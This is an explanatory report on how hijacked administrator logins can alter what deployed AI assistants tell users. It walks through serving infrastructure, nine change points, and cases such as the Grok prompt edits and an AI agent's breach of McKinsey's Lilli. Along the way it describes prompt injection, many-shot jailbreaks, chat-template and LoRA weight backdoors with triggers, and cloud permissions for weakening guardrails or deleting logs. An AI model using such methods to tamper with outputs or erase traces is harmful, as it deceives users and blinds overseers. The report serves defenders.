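# Administrator account hijacking and the security of model-serving infrastructure

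## How a deployed AI system is run and who administers it

Administrator account hijacking is the takeover of a login that can change how a computer system behaves for other people. If the system is an AI assistant, whoever holds the login can change what the assistant tells its users without retraining or tricking the model. The login may belong to an engineer, a supplier or a piece of software, and the change may be as small as one new sentence on a settings page.

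Model-serving infrastructure consists of the machines, software and settings that take a user's request, run the model and return the answer. Few organisations have the hardware, data and engineers to train and run a large language model, so a provider typically hosts the model and other organisations build applications around it (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, *From Models to Services*, 2026).

### The path of one question

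GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, is a good example because its team has published much of its design. A company's customer-service assistant has broadly the same parts. Suppose someone opens the GOV.UK app and types "How do I apply for a UTR?", a question about a tax reference number. This question comes from *GOV.UK Chat*, a record of how the assistant works that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025.

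According to the engineers' manual page *Support GOV.UK Chat*, the question travels from the phone to a proxy, a server that relays traffic, and then to the assistant's programming interface (API). At about this point most systems have a model gateway, software that checks requests and decides which model or provider answers them. A gateway may also authenticate callers, limit how many requests each can send and count usage for billing. In GOV.UK Chat, the main application checks requests. It rejects any question that contains what looks like a phone number, an email address or a card number, and saves the rest to a database. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service's account of building the system, describes two more checks. One blocks inappropriate questions. In the other, a language model sorts questions by type, so that a greeting or a request for advice is handled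 differently from a question that government guidance can answer.

The tax question is of the last type, so the application searches the retrieval store, a collection of documents, for passages to give the model along with the question. In October 2025, GOV.UK Chat's store held about 100,000 web pages, split into roughly 700,000 pieces. The search matches by meaning instead of exact wording, and a further step favours current and authoritative pages.

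The application then assembles the text that the model will read. This text includes the retrieved passages, the user's question and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and goes before every user's message. GOV.UK Chat's system prompt tells the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance and to write in GOV.UK style. Zhou and colleagues point out that models have no built-in barrier between these parts. The model receives them all as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

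An inference server is a program that loads a model's weights and computes the answer. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output. GOV.UK Chat uses Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that runs models for customers. The model in the October 2025 record was Claude Sonnet 4, from the American company Anthropic. The Government Digital Service did not train or alter it.

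Before the user sees the draft answer, a separate output filter checks it and can block or rewrite it. GOV.UK Chat sends the draft through a language model again to look for unwanted advice and problems of tone or quality. If the draft passes, the app shows it with links to its source pages.

### The control plane and its accounts

No step in that journey requires action by staff. They configure and update the system through the control plane, which consists of consoles, interfaces and pipelines. Some products gather most of it in one place. Microsoft's *Admin Configuration* describes a chat application in which a person with the Admin role can set system prompts, choose models, configure retrieval and adjust safety controls and logging from a single settings page. GOV.UK Chat's control plane is spread across an administration website, code repositories, release tools, the machines the application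 runs on, an Amazon cloud account and the publishing software that fills the retrieval store. When there is only one console, a single stolen login reaches nearly every part of the control plane. Spreading the control plane across several systems may limit what each login can reach, but it also creates more logins for an attacker to find.

Part of the control plane may also lie outside the operator's organisation. Zhou and colleagues note that when a customer uses a provider's public API, the provider runs the weights, the inference server and the gateway, and the customer runs only the application around them. In a private deployment, the customer controls or audits the environment where the weights run. Without extra mechanisms, customers who buy through a reseller cannot verify which model answers them.

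For defence purposes, an administrator account is any human or machine login that can change how the deployed system behaves for other people. Six kinds are common: the cloud owner, the cluster administrator, the release engineer, the prompt editor, the vendor support login and the service account. GOV.UK's public manuals for its engineers show how most of these work in practice.

The cloud owner has full rights over the account with the cloud company, and therefore over almost everything that runs inside it. GOV.UK calls the equivalent role "fulladmin". According to *Rules for getting production access*, most engineers can get this role in the live environment only with a colleague's approval and for up to 25 hours at a time, while platform engineers, who maintain the shared infrastructure, have a standing right to it for emergencies.

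A cluster administrator controls the group of machines that run the application's programs. GOV.UK's clusters run Kubernetes, widely used software that starts, stops and replaces programs across the machines. *Access a GOV.UK EKS cluster* lists two roles that can read and change everything in the cluster, including secrets, the passwords and keys that programs use to reach one another. Platform engineers can use one of these roles day to day without an approval process.

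Release engineers put new code into the live system. At GOV.UK, civil servants, contractors and apprentices can all have "Production Deploy" access, which lets them deploy applications. For the purpose of protecting the assistant's answers, an account with this access is an administrator account, because new code can alter any step in the path described above. The manual distinguishes this access from administration, which makes sense for managing staff.

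Prompt editors can change the system prompt, which in Microsoft's application they do on the settings page. According to *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the GOV.UK team instead keeps its assistant's prompts and some sensitive configuration, about 80 kilobytes of text in all, in a private repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, while most of the assistant's code is public. Anyone whose GitHub account can change that private repository may therefore be a prompt editor, even if they have never opened the assistant's administration website.

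A vendor support login lets a supplier's staff diagnose or repair a customer's system. Suppliers do not always need one; Anthropic gave the GOV.UK team engineering support, yet DSIT reports that no third party received access to data for developing the assistant. An operator has to ask each supplier which of its staff can reach the system, because their logins may not appear in the operator's staff directory.

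Service accounts belong to software instead of people. A release pipeline, for example, needs its own login to copy a new version into place. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend an alert whenever anything other than the authorised pipeline account changes the registry, the library of approved model files. The advice is sound, but the pipeline account is still valuable to an attacker, who could use it to replace a model file without setting off this alert.

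These six kinds still leave some people out. GOV.UK's publishing software sends each new or updated page to the assistant's search index automatically. An official who can publish guidance can therefore change what the assistant retrieves, and by the definition above that official's login is an administrator account too. (The index filters out some types of page, so this will not hold for every publisher.)

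The power to grant permissions matters as much as holding them. Staff need two specific permissions to change GOV.UK Chat's settings, but *Turning GOV.UK Chat off* explains that a "super admin" on the government's sign-on system can assign both to themselves. "Production Admin" access to GOV.UK includes super admin status, so an engineer who doesn't work on the assistant may be able to give themselves access to its settings page. Despite its name, Production Admin no longer brings full rights over the live cloud account.

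Powerful logins also tend to spread. Until May 2025, GOV.UK offered its engineers four cloud roles, from ReadOnly up to Admin. *Maintain a read-only IAM role* (2026) describes a survey of developers which found that most were defaulting to PowerUser, the second most powerful role, because ReadOnly did not show them everything. These examples all come from one public body that is unusually open about its arrangements, and other operators will divide the work differently. The underlying tools are common, though, and an operator that counts only people with "administrator" in their job title will probably miss most of the powerful accounts.

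### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists group the harms an attacker can cause under three properties. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read information. Integrity means that nobody has changed data or software without permission. Availability means that the system works when people need it. These are also standard aims for AI systems, and they come first among the aims listed in CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), produced by security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They also inform NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a set of security controls that the US standards institute is developing ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). The NIST project names model weights and configuration settings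 among the components to protect.

A hijacked administrator account can compromise the confidentiality, availability and integrity of an AI system. GOV.UK Chat keeps questions and answers for 12 months, and an intruder with the right staff login could read them. An intruder with access to the settings page could switch the assistant off, so that every request returned an error, and users would notice within minutes. An intruder could also rewrite the system prompt. The assistant would stay online and keep answering in its usual style, and no data would leave, but some answers would be wrong in a way the intruder chose.

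This last kind of harm, a loss of integrity, is the main concern with hijacked administrator accounts. It is called tampering, which means making an unauthorised change to a deployed system that alters its outputs. Tampering is harder to notice in a language model than in most software, because the model may word its answer differently each time and there is often no single correct output to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues similarly contrast the explicit symptoms of ordinary software faults with the implicit, context-dependent failures of language models.

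*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that integrity has also had less attention than availability and confidentiality. Outages cost companies money directly, so the paper expects market incentives to take care of availability. Confidentiality has at least one detailed defensive framework, from the research organisation RAND, but the paper finds no equivalent for integrity. It ranks the poisoning of training data above other routes of attack, which suits its focus on states and other capable adversaries corrupting the most advanced models. But an operator like the Government Digital Service, which trains no models, has little say over Anthropic's training data and far more control over who can edit its own system prompt.

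Research on model services shows a similar gap. Zhou and colleagues classified 120 studies and found 53 on "behavioural integrity", which covers attempts to make a model break its rules through what it reads or learns. Only 7 concerned "service integrity", roughly whether customers get the model and billing they contracted for. None of their six classes of attacker is an outsider with a stolen administrator login. The closest is the dishonest provider, who can see every prompt and output and controls the serving configuration. Someone who hijacked the provider's accounts could gain much the same powers without the provider knowing.

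### How hijacking differs from other attacks

Most published attacks on AI systems work through the text a model reads or the data it learned from. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) sorts attacks by whether they enter through the training data, the infrastructure or the user's side. Account hijacking enters through the infrastructure and is easy to confuse with four better-known attacks.

Prompt injection places hostile text in the model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a product-review page. An attacker has hidden a sentence on the page saying that the user has authorised a tip to the page's creator and telling the assistant to pay it. The attacker needs no login, only a page that the assistant will read. A hijacker can put the same sentence in the system prompt, where it carries the operator's authority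 and reaches every conversation. *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) studies this second situation and assumes that the model itself remains intact.

DSIT defines jailbreaking as a user eliciting an output outside the assistant's intended use. One method fills the conversation with hundreds of invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with forbidden requests, until the real model follows the pattern. The resulting answer normally goes to the user who made the attack, whereas an account hijacker changes the answers that other people receive.

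Attackers poison training data before a model is deployed. They plant documents where a developer will collect them, and the model learns a hidden behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that a trigger switches on, in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Removing such a behaviour may require retraining the model, while a tampered system prompt can be fixed by restoring the old text, if somebody notices the change.

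Theft of weights is a breach of confidentiality. Zhou and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers recovered one layer of the weights of OpenAI production models for less than $20, using only the detailed probabilities that the public interface returned. This did not change the models' answers. It helps a defender to distinguish theft from tampering, because a copied model and an altered one call for different responses. Some writers use "tampering" for both. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), for example, includes the extraction of a deployed model in its definition.

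A false document in a retrieval store might come from an outsider who got a web page into the collection or from someone with the store's login, and the wrong answer would look the same to a user. The first case calls for better checks on incoming documents, but in the second those checks may achieve nothing until the operator shuts the intruder out of the account.

### The order of work

Anyone protecting such a system, or assessing how well it is protected, should start by listing the accounts, because nobody can protect an account they don't know about. The next step is to keep attackers out of those accounts. Some attackers will get in anyway, and others will be insiders who already have legitimate access, so the operator also has to limit what one account can change by itself. The operator then has to verify that the running software and settings are the approved ones, detect altered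 answers that the earlier measures missed, and restore the system. The operator also has legal duties, some of which apply before any attack.

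## What an administrator can change and how each change alters the answers

An administrator can change a deployed assistant's answers at nine points, from a sentence on a settings page to the code of the inference server. This section lists them roughly in order of effort, assuming the intruder already has a login for each one. The Government Digital Service rents its model, so none of its own logins should give access to the last few, but an organisation that runs an open model on its own machines has logins for all nine.

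### The system prompt

Changing the system prompt takes the least effort because it is written in ordinary prose, and the change affects every conversation that uses the prompt. Even a sentence or two can have unintended effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a length limit that the company added to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in April 2026. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests then revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the limit four days after release. An intruder would word the change deliberately to alter the answers, as whoever made the unauthorised edit to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025 presumably did.

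Editing a shared prompt in Amazon Bedrock changes an application's answers only if the application uses the prompt's draft rather than a saved version. Writing in The Hacker News (2026), Eli Shparaga of the security company XM Cyber lists UpdatePrompt, which covers editing shared prompts, among the single Bedrock permissions that let their holder subvert an AI application. Shparaga warns that such an edit changes the AI's behaviour "in-flight", with no new release of the application. AWS's *Deploy a prompt to your application using versions in Prompt management* explains that saving a prompt changes its draft, while applications in production are meant to use a version, which is a snapshot of the draft. An application that requests version 7 keeps getting version 7 even if the draft changes. To change that application's answers, an intruder would also need permission to create a new version,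 which AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* lists separately, and a way to point the application at it.

### Sampling settings and the chat template

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Sampling settings control how the server picks. The best known is temperature, T. The server raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the right token has a probability of 90% and a wrong one has 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 2 lowers the odds from 9:1 to 3:1, so the server picks the wrong token a quarter of the time.

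An intruder can use such settings to make answers erratic, but can't easily use them to make the model assert a particular falsehood. The same is true of the setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium in March 2026, and users soon reported that the product felt less intelligent. Most users kept the new default even after the company made the choice more visible.

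The chat template is more useful to an intruder. It is a small program that turns the system prompt and the conversation into the sequence of tokens that the model reads. Because it is a program, an intruder can make it add a hidden instruction only when the user's message includes a certain phrase. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested this on 18 models from seven families, with 500 factual questions in each of four conditions. With both the altered template and the trigger phrase, average accuracy fell from about 90% to 15%. With only one of the two, it moved by 1.7 percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered a doctor instead of a priest.

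The change took fewer than ten lines and no training. It survives restarts because the template sits inside the model file and the server runs it on every request. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a variant in which the hidden instruction follows the operator's system prompt instead of preceding it. In both papers the attacker publishes a doctored model for others to download. An administrator who can replace the model file on the operator's own server could make the same change, and the weights and the system prompt page would still look untouched.

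Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered files to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, and its security scans raised no warning. A line-by-line comparison of the template with the publisher's original does catch the change. The researchers doubt that this is practical at scale, since many organisations customise their templates and would get false alarms. An operator that keeps a copy of its own approved template can compare against that instead.

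### The output filter

Bedrock calls its output filters guardrails. Shparaga notes that one permission lets its holder lower a guardrail's thresholds or remove restricted topics, and another lets its holder delete the guardrail. Loosening a filter lets through what the model would have written anyway and adds no false statements of its own, so it matters most in combination with another change, such as a tampered prompt that produces advice the filter would have stopped. An intruder can also tighten a filter so that it blocks correct answers on one subject.

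A guardrail's settings include the message that users see in place of a blocked answer. In AWS's *Guardrail API Example*, a fictional finance company uses this message to send people to its customer service team. Anyone who can edit the message could insert a false phone number, which would reach every user whose answer the guardrail blocks.

Guardrails have drafts and numbered versions, as prompts do. AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration* allows an application to name either a version number or DRAFT, and edits to the guardrail reach an application set to DRAFT without a separate publishing step. An operator also cannot set stricter access rules for the live version than for the draft, because a guardrail's access policies apply to all its versions, according to AWS's *Deploy your guardrail*. CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in a cloud account, records changes to guardrails and the access key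 used to make them. A published detection rule, Detection.FYI's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened*, searches the log for such changes.

### The retrieval store

Someone who edits the retrieval store changes the evidence the model uses. The model can follow its instructions and still give a wrong answer, with a link to a page that appears to support it. Deleting the correct page can do as much harm as adding a false one. Only users whose questions match the changed document get a different answer.

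AWS lists write permissions for adding and deleting documents in a Bedrock knowledge base, but an attacker can bypass them in two ways. One is to change the original documents, which the next synchronisation copies into the store. The other is to change the database that holds the searchable index. Shparaga points out that stored credentials for outside databases such as Pinecone and Redis can give an attacker full control of the index. The write then happens on another company's system and may not appear in the operator's cloud log. Rebuilding the index from clean sources removes a change made in the index, but if a source document is false, the rebuild restores the false content.

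### Gateway routing

An intruder who changes a rule in the model gateway can send requests to a weaker model or one that the intruder controls. Rules often depend on the customer, the region or the length of the request, so an intruder can easily redirect a small share of traffic. AWS also defines write permissions for updating a custom model's deployment and a marketplace model's endpoint, the address to which an application sends requests. An intruder can make changes behind the endpoint without altering the application's own settings.

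Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a 2025 accident that gives an idea of how many requests a routing error can affect. From 5 August, some requests to its model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs and came back with worse answers. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to load balancing then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than the average user.

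### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of add-on weights that adjusts a model for one task. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 adds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. One server can hold several adapters and use a different one for each customer.

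Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that teach a small model to flag prompt injection attacks. With 25 poisoned examples, 4.2% of the training set, the adapter labelled every test attack that came with the trigger phrase as harmless. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.7%, the same as without poisoning. Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect on this model, but five made the backdoor work 58% of the time in a larger model with 7 billion weights.

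Existing detectors for such adapters are not yet reliable. Lelle's behavioural test feeds the model varied phrases and looks for odd reactions. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when some phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83–87% of the poisoned ones without false alarms. A statistic computed from the weights alone worked perfectly on the small model but did little better than guessing on the larger one. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also proposes a test that uses only the weights, but generally assumes that the attacker has not adapted to it. That assumption is generous, since the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one kind of malicious adapter that evaded a weight-based detector every time. *LoRAScan* (2026) instead monitors the adapter while it runs and rejects inputs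 that cause a sudden spike of activity. According to its ethics statement, attackers might learn to smooth out the spikes.

All this research is for people who download adapters from strangers. If an intruder swaps an operator's own adapter, the operator is in a better position than those people because it can compare the file with the one it approved.

### The full weights

Changing a model's weights used to require training data, computing power and expertise, but now requires less. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five general-purpose AI models the weights of smaller models and a written description of a backdoor to insert. The editing models had no examples of the task and could not run the model they were altering. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, changed 0.02% of the weights in a news classifier. The classifier then labelled all 1,710 test articles containing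 the trigger as sports, while its accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. GPT-6 Astra was the only one of the five to succeed on all three models in the study.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, used a more conventional method and changed far less, about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.8 billion weights, in 332 seconds. On eight reference prompts, the altered model's top-ranked next token matched the original's at every position checked. Tanveer's scanner correctly identified four of five backdoored models, but it labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it could not clear a model for use.

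These results come from small models and simple outputs, a news label in one case and a short marker in the other, so they are weaker evidence about persuasive false answers from a large assistant. But once an intruder has write access to the files, a large model is not much harder to overwrite than a small one, and the altered file loads again after every restart. Any edit also changes the file's digital fingerprint, so signatures on weights help detect tampering.

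### The inference server's code

Code in the inference server can replace an answer completely, for any customer and on any condition, regardless of what the prompt and weights would have produced. Of the nine changes, this one takes the most skill, because the administrator must write the code and keep the server stable. Changes to server code can have confusing results, as another of Anthropic's accidents in 2025 showed. New code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, and the server sometimes dropped the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault behaved differently when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

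A change made only in a running program's memory disappears at the next restart and may leave no record, but if the intruder alters the stored image from which new machines start, every machine started from that image will have the change.

Programs around the model can be easier targets than the model itself. Bedrock agents are assistants that use tools to carry out tasks, and those tools often run as small programs, called functions, on Amazon's Lambda service. Shparaga notes that anyone with permission to update a function's code can manipulate the agent's responses. That is a Lambda permission, so a review of only Bedrock permissions will miss it.

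### The changes compared

The entries below describe common designs, and a particular system may differ.

| Change point | How the answer changes | Who gets altered answers | After a restart | Usual trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model follows new instructions | Everyone whose conversation uses the prompt | Remains | Prompt history, settings log |
| Sampling settings | The server picks less suitable tokens | Everyone on the default settings | Remains if saved in the configuration | Configuration history |
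| Chat template | The server adds hidden text to the input | Everyone, or users whose messages contain a trigger | Remains | Altered template in the model file |
| Output filter | Bad answers get through, or good ones don't | Users whose answers meet the changed rule | Remains | Filter history, cloud activity log |
| Retrieval store | The model relies on false or missing evidence | Users whose questions match the changed document | Remains | Document history, database log |
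| Gateway routing | A different model answers | Whatever share of requests the rule selects | Remains if saved in the configuration | Routing history, model name in request logs |
| Adapter | Add-on weights shift the model's behaviour | Customers or tasks that use the adapter | Remains | Altered adapter file |
| Full weights | The model itself behaves differently | Everyone, or users whose messages contain a trigger | Remains | Altered weight file |
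| Inference server code | The program alters or replaces the answer | Anyone the code selects | Remains if in the stored image | Build and release records, or none |

An intruder may be able to remove the traces in the last column. Bedrock can log every prompt and answer, and Shparaga describes permissions that let their holder send those logs elsewhere or delete them. These permissions don't change any answers, but a defender should treat them as seriously as permissions that do.

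### Why narrow changes are harder to notice

If an assistant answers 10,000 questions a day with 90% accuracy, a broad change that cuts accuracy to 15% would make it useless, and users would complain within the hour. If the same change applied only to a topic that comes up in one question in a thousand, overall accuracy would fall by 0.075 percentage points, or seven or eight extra wrong answers a day. In the experiments by Fogel and colleagues, accuracy varied by more than 20 times that amount between runs in which the backdoor was not active.

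Test questions are of limited help in detecting a change. If an operator picks 50 questions at random, the chance that at least one touches the altered topic is about 5%. Asking the same 50 every day does not raise that chance. If the change applies to only one customer, tests from the operator's own account will never trigger it.

Anthropic's faults were hard to find even though they were accidental. In 2025 the company could not distinguish early complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, weeks after the misrouting began. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. In 2026 three changes each affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so together they looked like a vague general decline. An intruder who deliberately chose a topic or customer and wrote a plausible wrong answer for it would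 be even harder to detect through user feedback.

The system's files and settings are a better place to look for tampering. Comparing a prompt with its approved text exposes a hidden instruction equally well whether it affects one customer or all of them. For weights, the comparison shows only that something changed, but that is enough reason to take the file out of service.

### An insurer with 60 logins

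Northmoor Mutual is a fictional insurer whose assistant tells policyholders whether their damage is likely to be covered and what evidence to send. The assistant uses an open model on rented Google machines, with an adapter trained on past claims letters. The policy documents, adapter files and model files are in cloud storage. The system has 60 logins, which the security team has sorted by the change points each one can reach.

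| Logins | Number | Change points they reach |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers who only chat | 18 | None |
| Senior handlers, role "standard user" | 8 | Retrieval store |
| Auditors who see only dashboards | 5 | None |
| Analysts, role "viewer" on the cloud project | 4 | Retrieval store, template, adapter, weights |
| Prompt editors | 4 | System prompt, sampling settings, output filter |
| Developers, role "user" | 7 | System prompt, sampling settings, retrieval store |
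| Platform engineers and cloud owners | 6 | All nine |
| Supplier's support staff | 2 | Gateway routing, server code |
| Document-copying account | 1 | Retrieval store |
| Adapter-training account | 1 | Adapter |
| Release pipeline | 1 | Template, adapter, weights, server code |
| Gateway's own account | 1 | Gateway routing |
| Monitoring accounts | 2 | None |

At Northmoor, 35 of the 60 logins can change what policyholders read. Before this exercise, Northmoor would have named only six administrators, the platform engineers and cloud owners. The retrieval store is the most exposed point because 26 logins can alter it, while 17 can alter the system prompt and 11 can alter the weights.

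The analysts could change the model even though their role is supposed to be read-only. A similar role exists on Google's Vertex AI platform, where customers can run clusters with Ray, software that spreads AI work across many machines. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found that the standard "Vertex AI Viewer" role let its holder take full control of such a cluster and, through the cluster's own service account, read and write in storage. Google replied that the service was "working as intended", although it passed the report to its product team. Northmoor trains its adapter on a cluster of this kind, so a viewer could overwrite a model file, and the server would load the altered copy the next time it started.

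Microsoft has counterparts to the other mild-sounding roles. In one of its agent products, a "Standard User" can't approve actions or create custom agents but can upload documents to the knowledge base, according to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*. In Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, Microsoft describes the "Foundry User" role as granting reader access plus "data actions", which include building and developing in a project. People with this role can create agents. Microsoft uses "control plane" more narrowly than this report usually does. It counts creating deployments as control-plane work, but building agents and uploading files as data-plane work. A reviewer who checks only the control-plane permissions will therefore miss people who can change answers. Microsoft advises examining both lists of permissions to see what a role can do.

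Microsoft's general "Owner" role does not allow its holder to build in a Foundry project. But an Owner can assign any role to anyone, including themselves, so they can give themselves a role that does allow it.

Foundry accepts access keys as an alternative to personal logins, and a key gives full access regardless of the holder's role. Microsoft's documentation includes a sample custom role meant only for building agents, but one of its permissions lets the holder list the account's keys. Unless the operator has disabled key access, someone with this role can apparently use a key to get round its limits. Northmoor's count of 60 leaves out keys, so the true number of ways in is probably higher.

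Service accounts need the same scrutiny. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an AWS toolkit for deploying agents automatically created roles with broad privileges across the whole cloud account. Northmoor's adapter-training account is meant to reach only one change point, but it might reach all nine if a toolkit had set it up with default permissions.

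### The inventory

To build its inventory, Northmoor's team needs to start from each change point and work back to every login, key and program that can write to it. For each change point, the inventory should record:

- where the text, file or code is kept, and which copy is the approved one
- which version the live application requests, and whether it reads a draft
- the exact permissions that allow a change, including those for storage, databases and functions outside the AI service
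- every login and key that holds those permissions, or can grant them to itself
- how soon a change reaches users, and whether a restart removes it
- where the record of a change goes, and who can alter or delete that record

Each login, including service accounts and supplier logins, also needs a named owner. The inventory should identify roles by their permanent ID as well as their name, because names can change. Microsoft recently renamed its Foundry roles, and the old names still appear in some places. Somebody should check any role described as read-only by logging in to a test copy of the system with that role and trying to make a change.

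## Recorded cases of altered outputs and of access that would have allowed it

An inventory like Northmoor's lists the logins that someone could use to change an assistant's answers. There are few publicly known cases of someone using such access without permission. What matters most in each case is whether real users received altered answers and whether the person responsible was an insider or an outsider. An insider already has a login, so better sign-in checks would not have stopped them. If no user received an altered answer, the case is evidence only that someone had the access.

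| Case | Who acted | What the access reached | Altered answers for users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit r1, a pocket assistant, 2024 | Outsiders with leaked keys | Spoken answers | None reported |
| Grok, xAI's chatbot, February 2025 | An employee | System prompt | Yes |
| Grok, May 2025 | Apparently an employee | System prompt | Yes |
| Amazon Q, a coding assistant, July 2025 | An outsider with a build system's token | Instructions to the assistant | No, according to Amazon |
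| Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant, February 2026 | Outside researchers without a login | System prompts | No |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Outside researchers | An internal code repository | No |

There is no confirmed public case in which an outsider took over an administrator account and changed what a live AI system told its users.

### Grok

Grok has its own app and an account on the social network X, where it replies publicly to people who mention it. Unusual answers there are much easier to spot than in a private chat.

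In February 2025 some users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, then opened the reasoning that the model displays before its answer. The reasoning referred to an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who then led its engineering, confirmed that the instruction was in the system prompt. He said an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and the company removed it when users pointed it out. He also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. If his account is right, xAI's controls allowed one person to change the live prompt alone.

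At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, three months after the previous incident, somebody edited the prompt of the Grok account on X. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects, including baseball. The next day xAI said that the edit added an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke company policy, and that whoever made it had circumvented the code review for prompt changes.

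xAI did not name the person or explain how they bypassed the review. It promised to stop "xAI employees" from changing the prompt without review, which suggests that an employee was responsible. However, an outsider with an employee's stolen login could have made the same edit, and xAI published nothing that rules this out.

xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

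Less than two months later, on 8 July, the Grok account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed the behaviour to its own update. New code upstream of the model had brought back old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post that Grok was answering, which led it to give extremist replies to extremist posts. The update was live for 16 hours. The company had made the change itself, so this was not tampering, although the results were arguably worse than in May. X users could not tell from Grok's replies whether the cause was tampering or a company update, and had to rely on xAI's explanation.

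The July episode also gives some evidence about the remedies. Journalists used the prompts xAI had published to find a recently added line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and to see when xAI removed it. But the file on GitHub is a copy, so readers can't confirm that the live system uses the same text. They also can't see what other code adds to the prompt, and xAI attributed the July fault to that code. The faulty update ran on a public account for 16 hours, which is a long time if the monitoring team was watching it day and night. The extra review checks are the most important remedy for preventing tampering, and the hardest to assess. xAI does not seem to have published a description or an outside audit of them, and the July episode did not test them because nobody was trying to get round them.

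### McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey built Lilli for its staff, who use it to search the firm's research and analyse documents. CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, set an AI agent to attack it on 28 February 2026. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent started without a login and within two hours could read and write the entire production database.

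The agent got in through a flaw in the web application rather than with a stolen password. Lilli's programming interface had more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which did not require a login. One of the 22 was open to SQL injection, an old type of flaw that lets part of a web request become part of a database command. The database normally runs such a command with the rights of the application's own login, so the agent in effect had a service account's access without stealing its credentials. An inventory of logins would not have listed this way in.

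The database also held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall found 95 configurations covering 12 types of model. With write access, an attacker could have changed the instructions behind every consultant's answers. CodeWall suggests that an attacker might have subtly altered financial advice or removed the rules about confidential data. CodeWall did not try this and says it tested only as much as it needed to confirm the flaws. There is no report that anybody else changed a prompt.

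CodeWall says that the following were exposed:

- 46.5 million chat messages
- 728,000 files
- 57,000 user accounts
- 3.68 million passages from the retrieval store

CodeWall notified McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the next day. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, a McKinsey spokesperson said an outside forensic firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information. That reply concerns confidentiality and leaves open whether the firm also compared Lilli's prompts with approved copies.

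McKinsey acknowledged the flaw, but the scale of the access is less certain. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, points out that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and did not separate the records its agent could have reached from those it actually retrieved. The totals might be row counts that the agent read from the database's metadata. Kiledjian also questions the two-hour figure, since extracting data through this kind of flaw is usually slow, though detailed error messages may have sped it up. Kiledjian relied on published material and had no access to McKinsey's systems. CodeWall describes the 57,000 accounts as every employee on the platform, but gives McKinsey's workforce as a little over 43,000. Former staff might account for the difference.

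Other listings of the case do little to confirm it. The only report attached to the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1412*, is CodeWall's own post. CodeWall also had a commercial reason to make the finding sound as large as possible.

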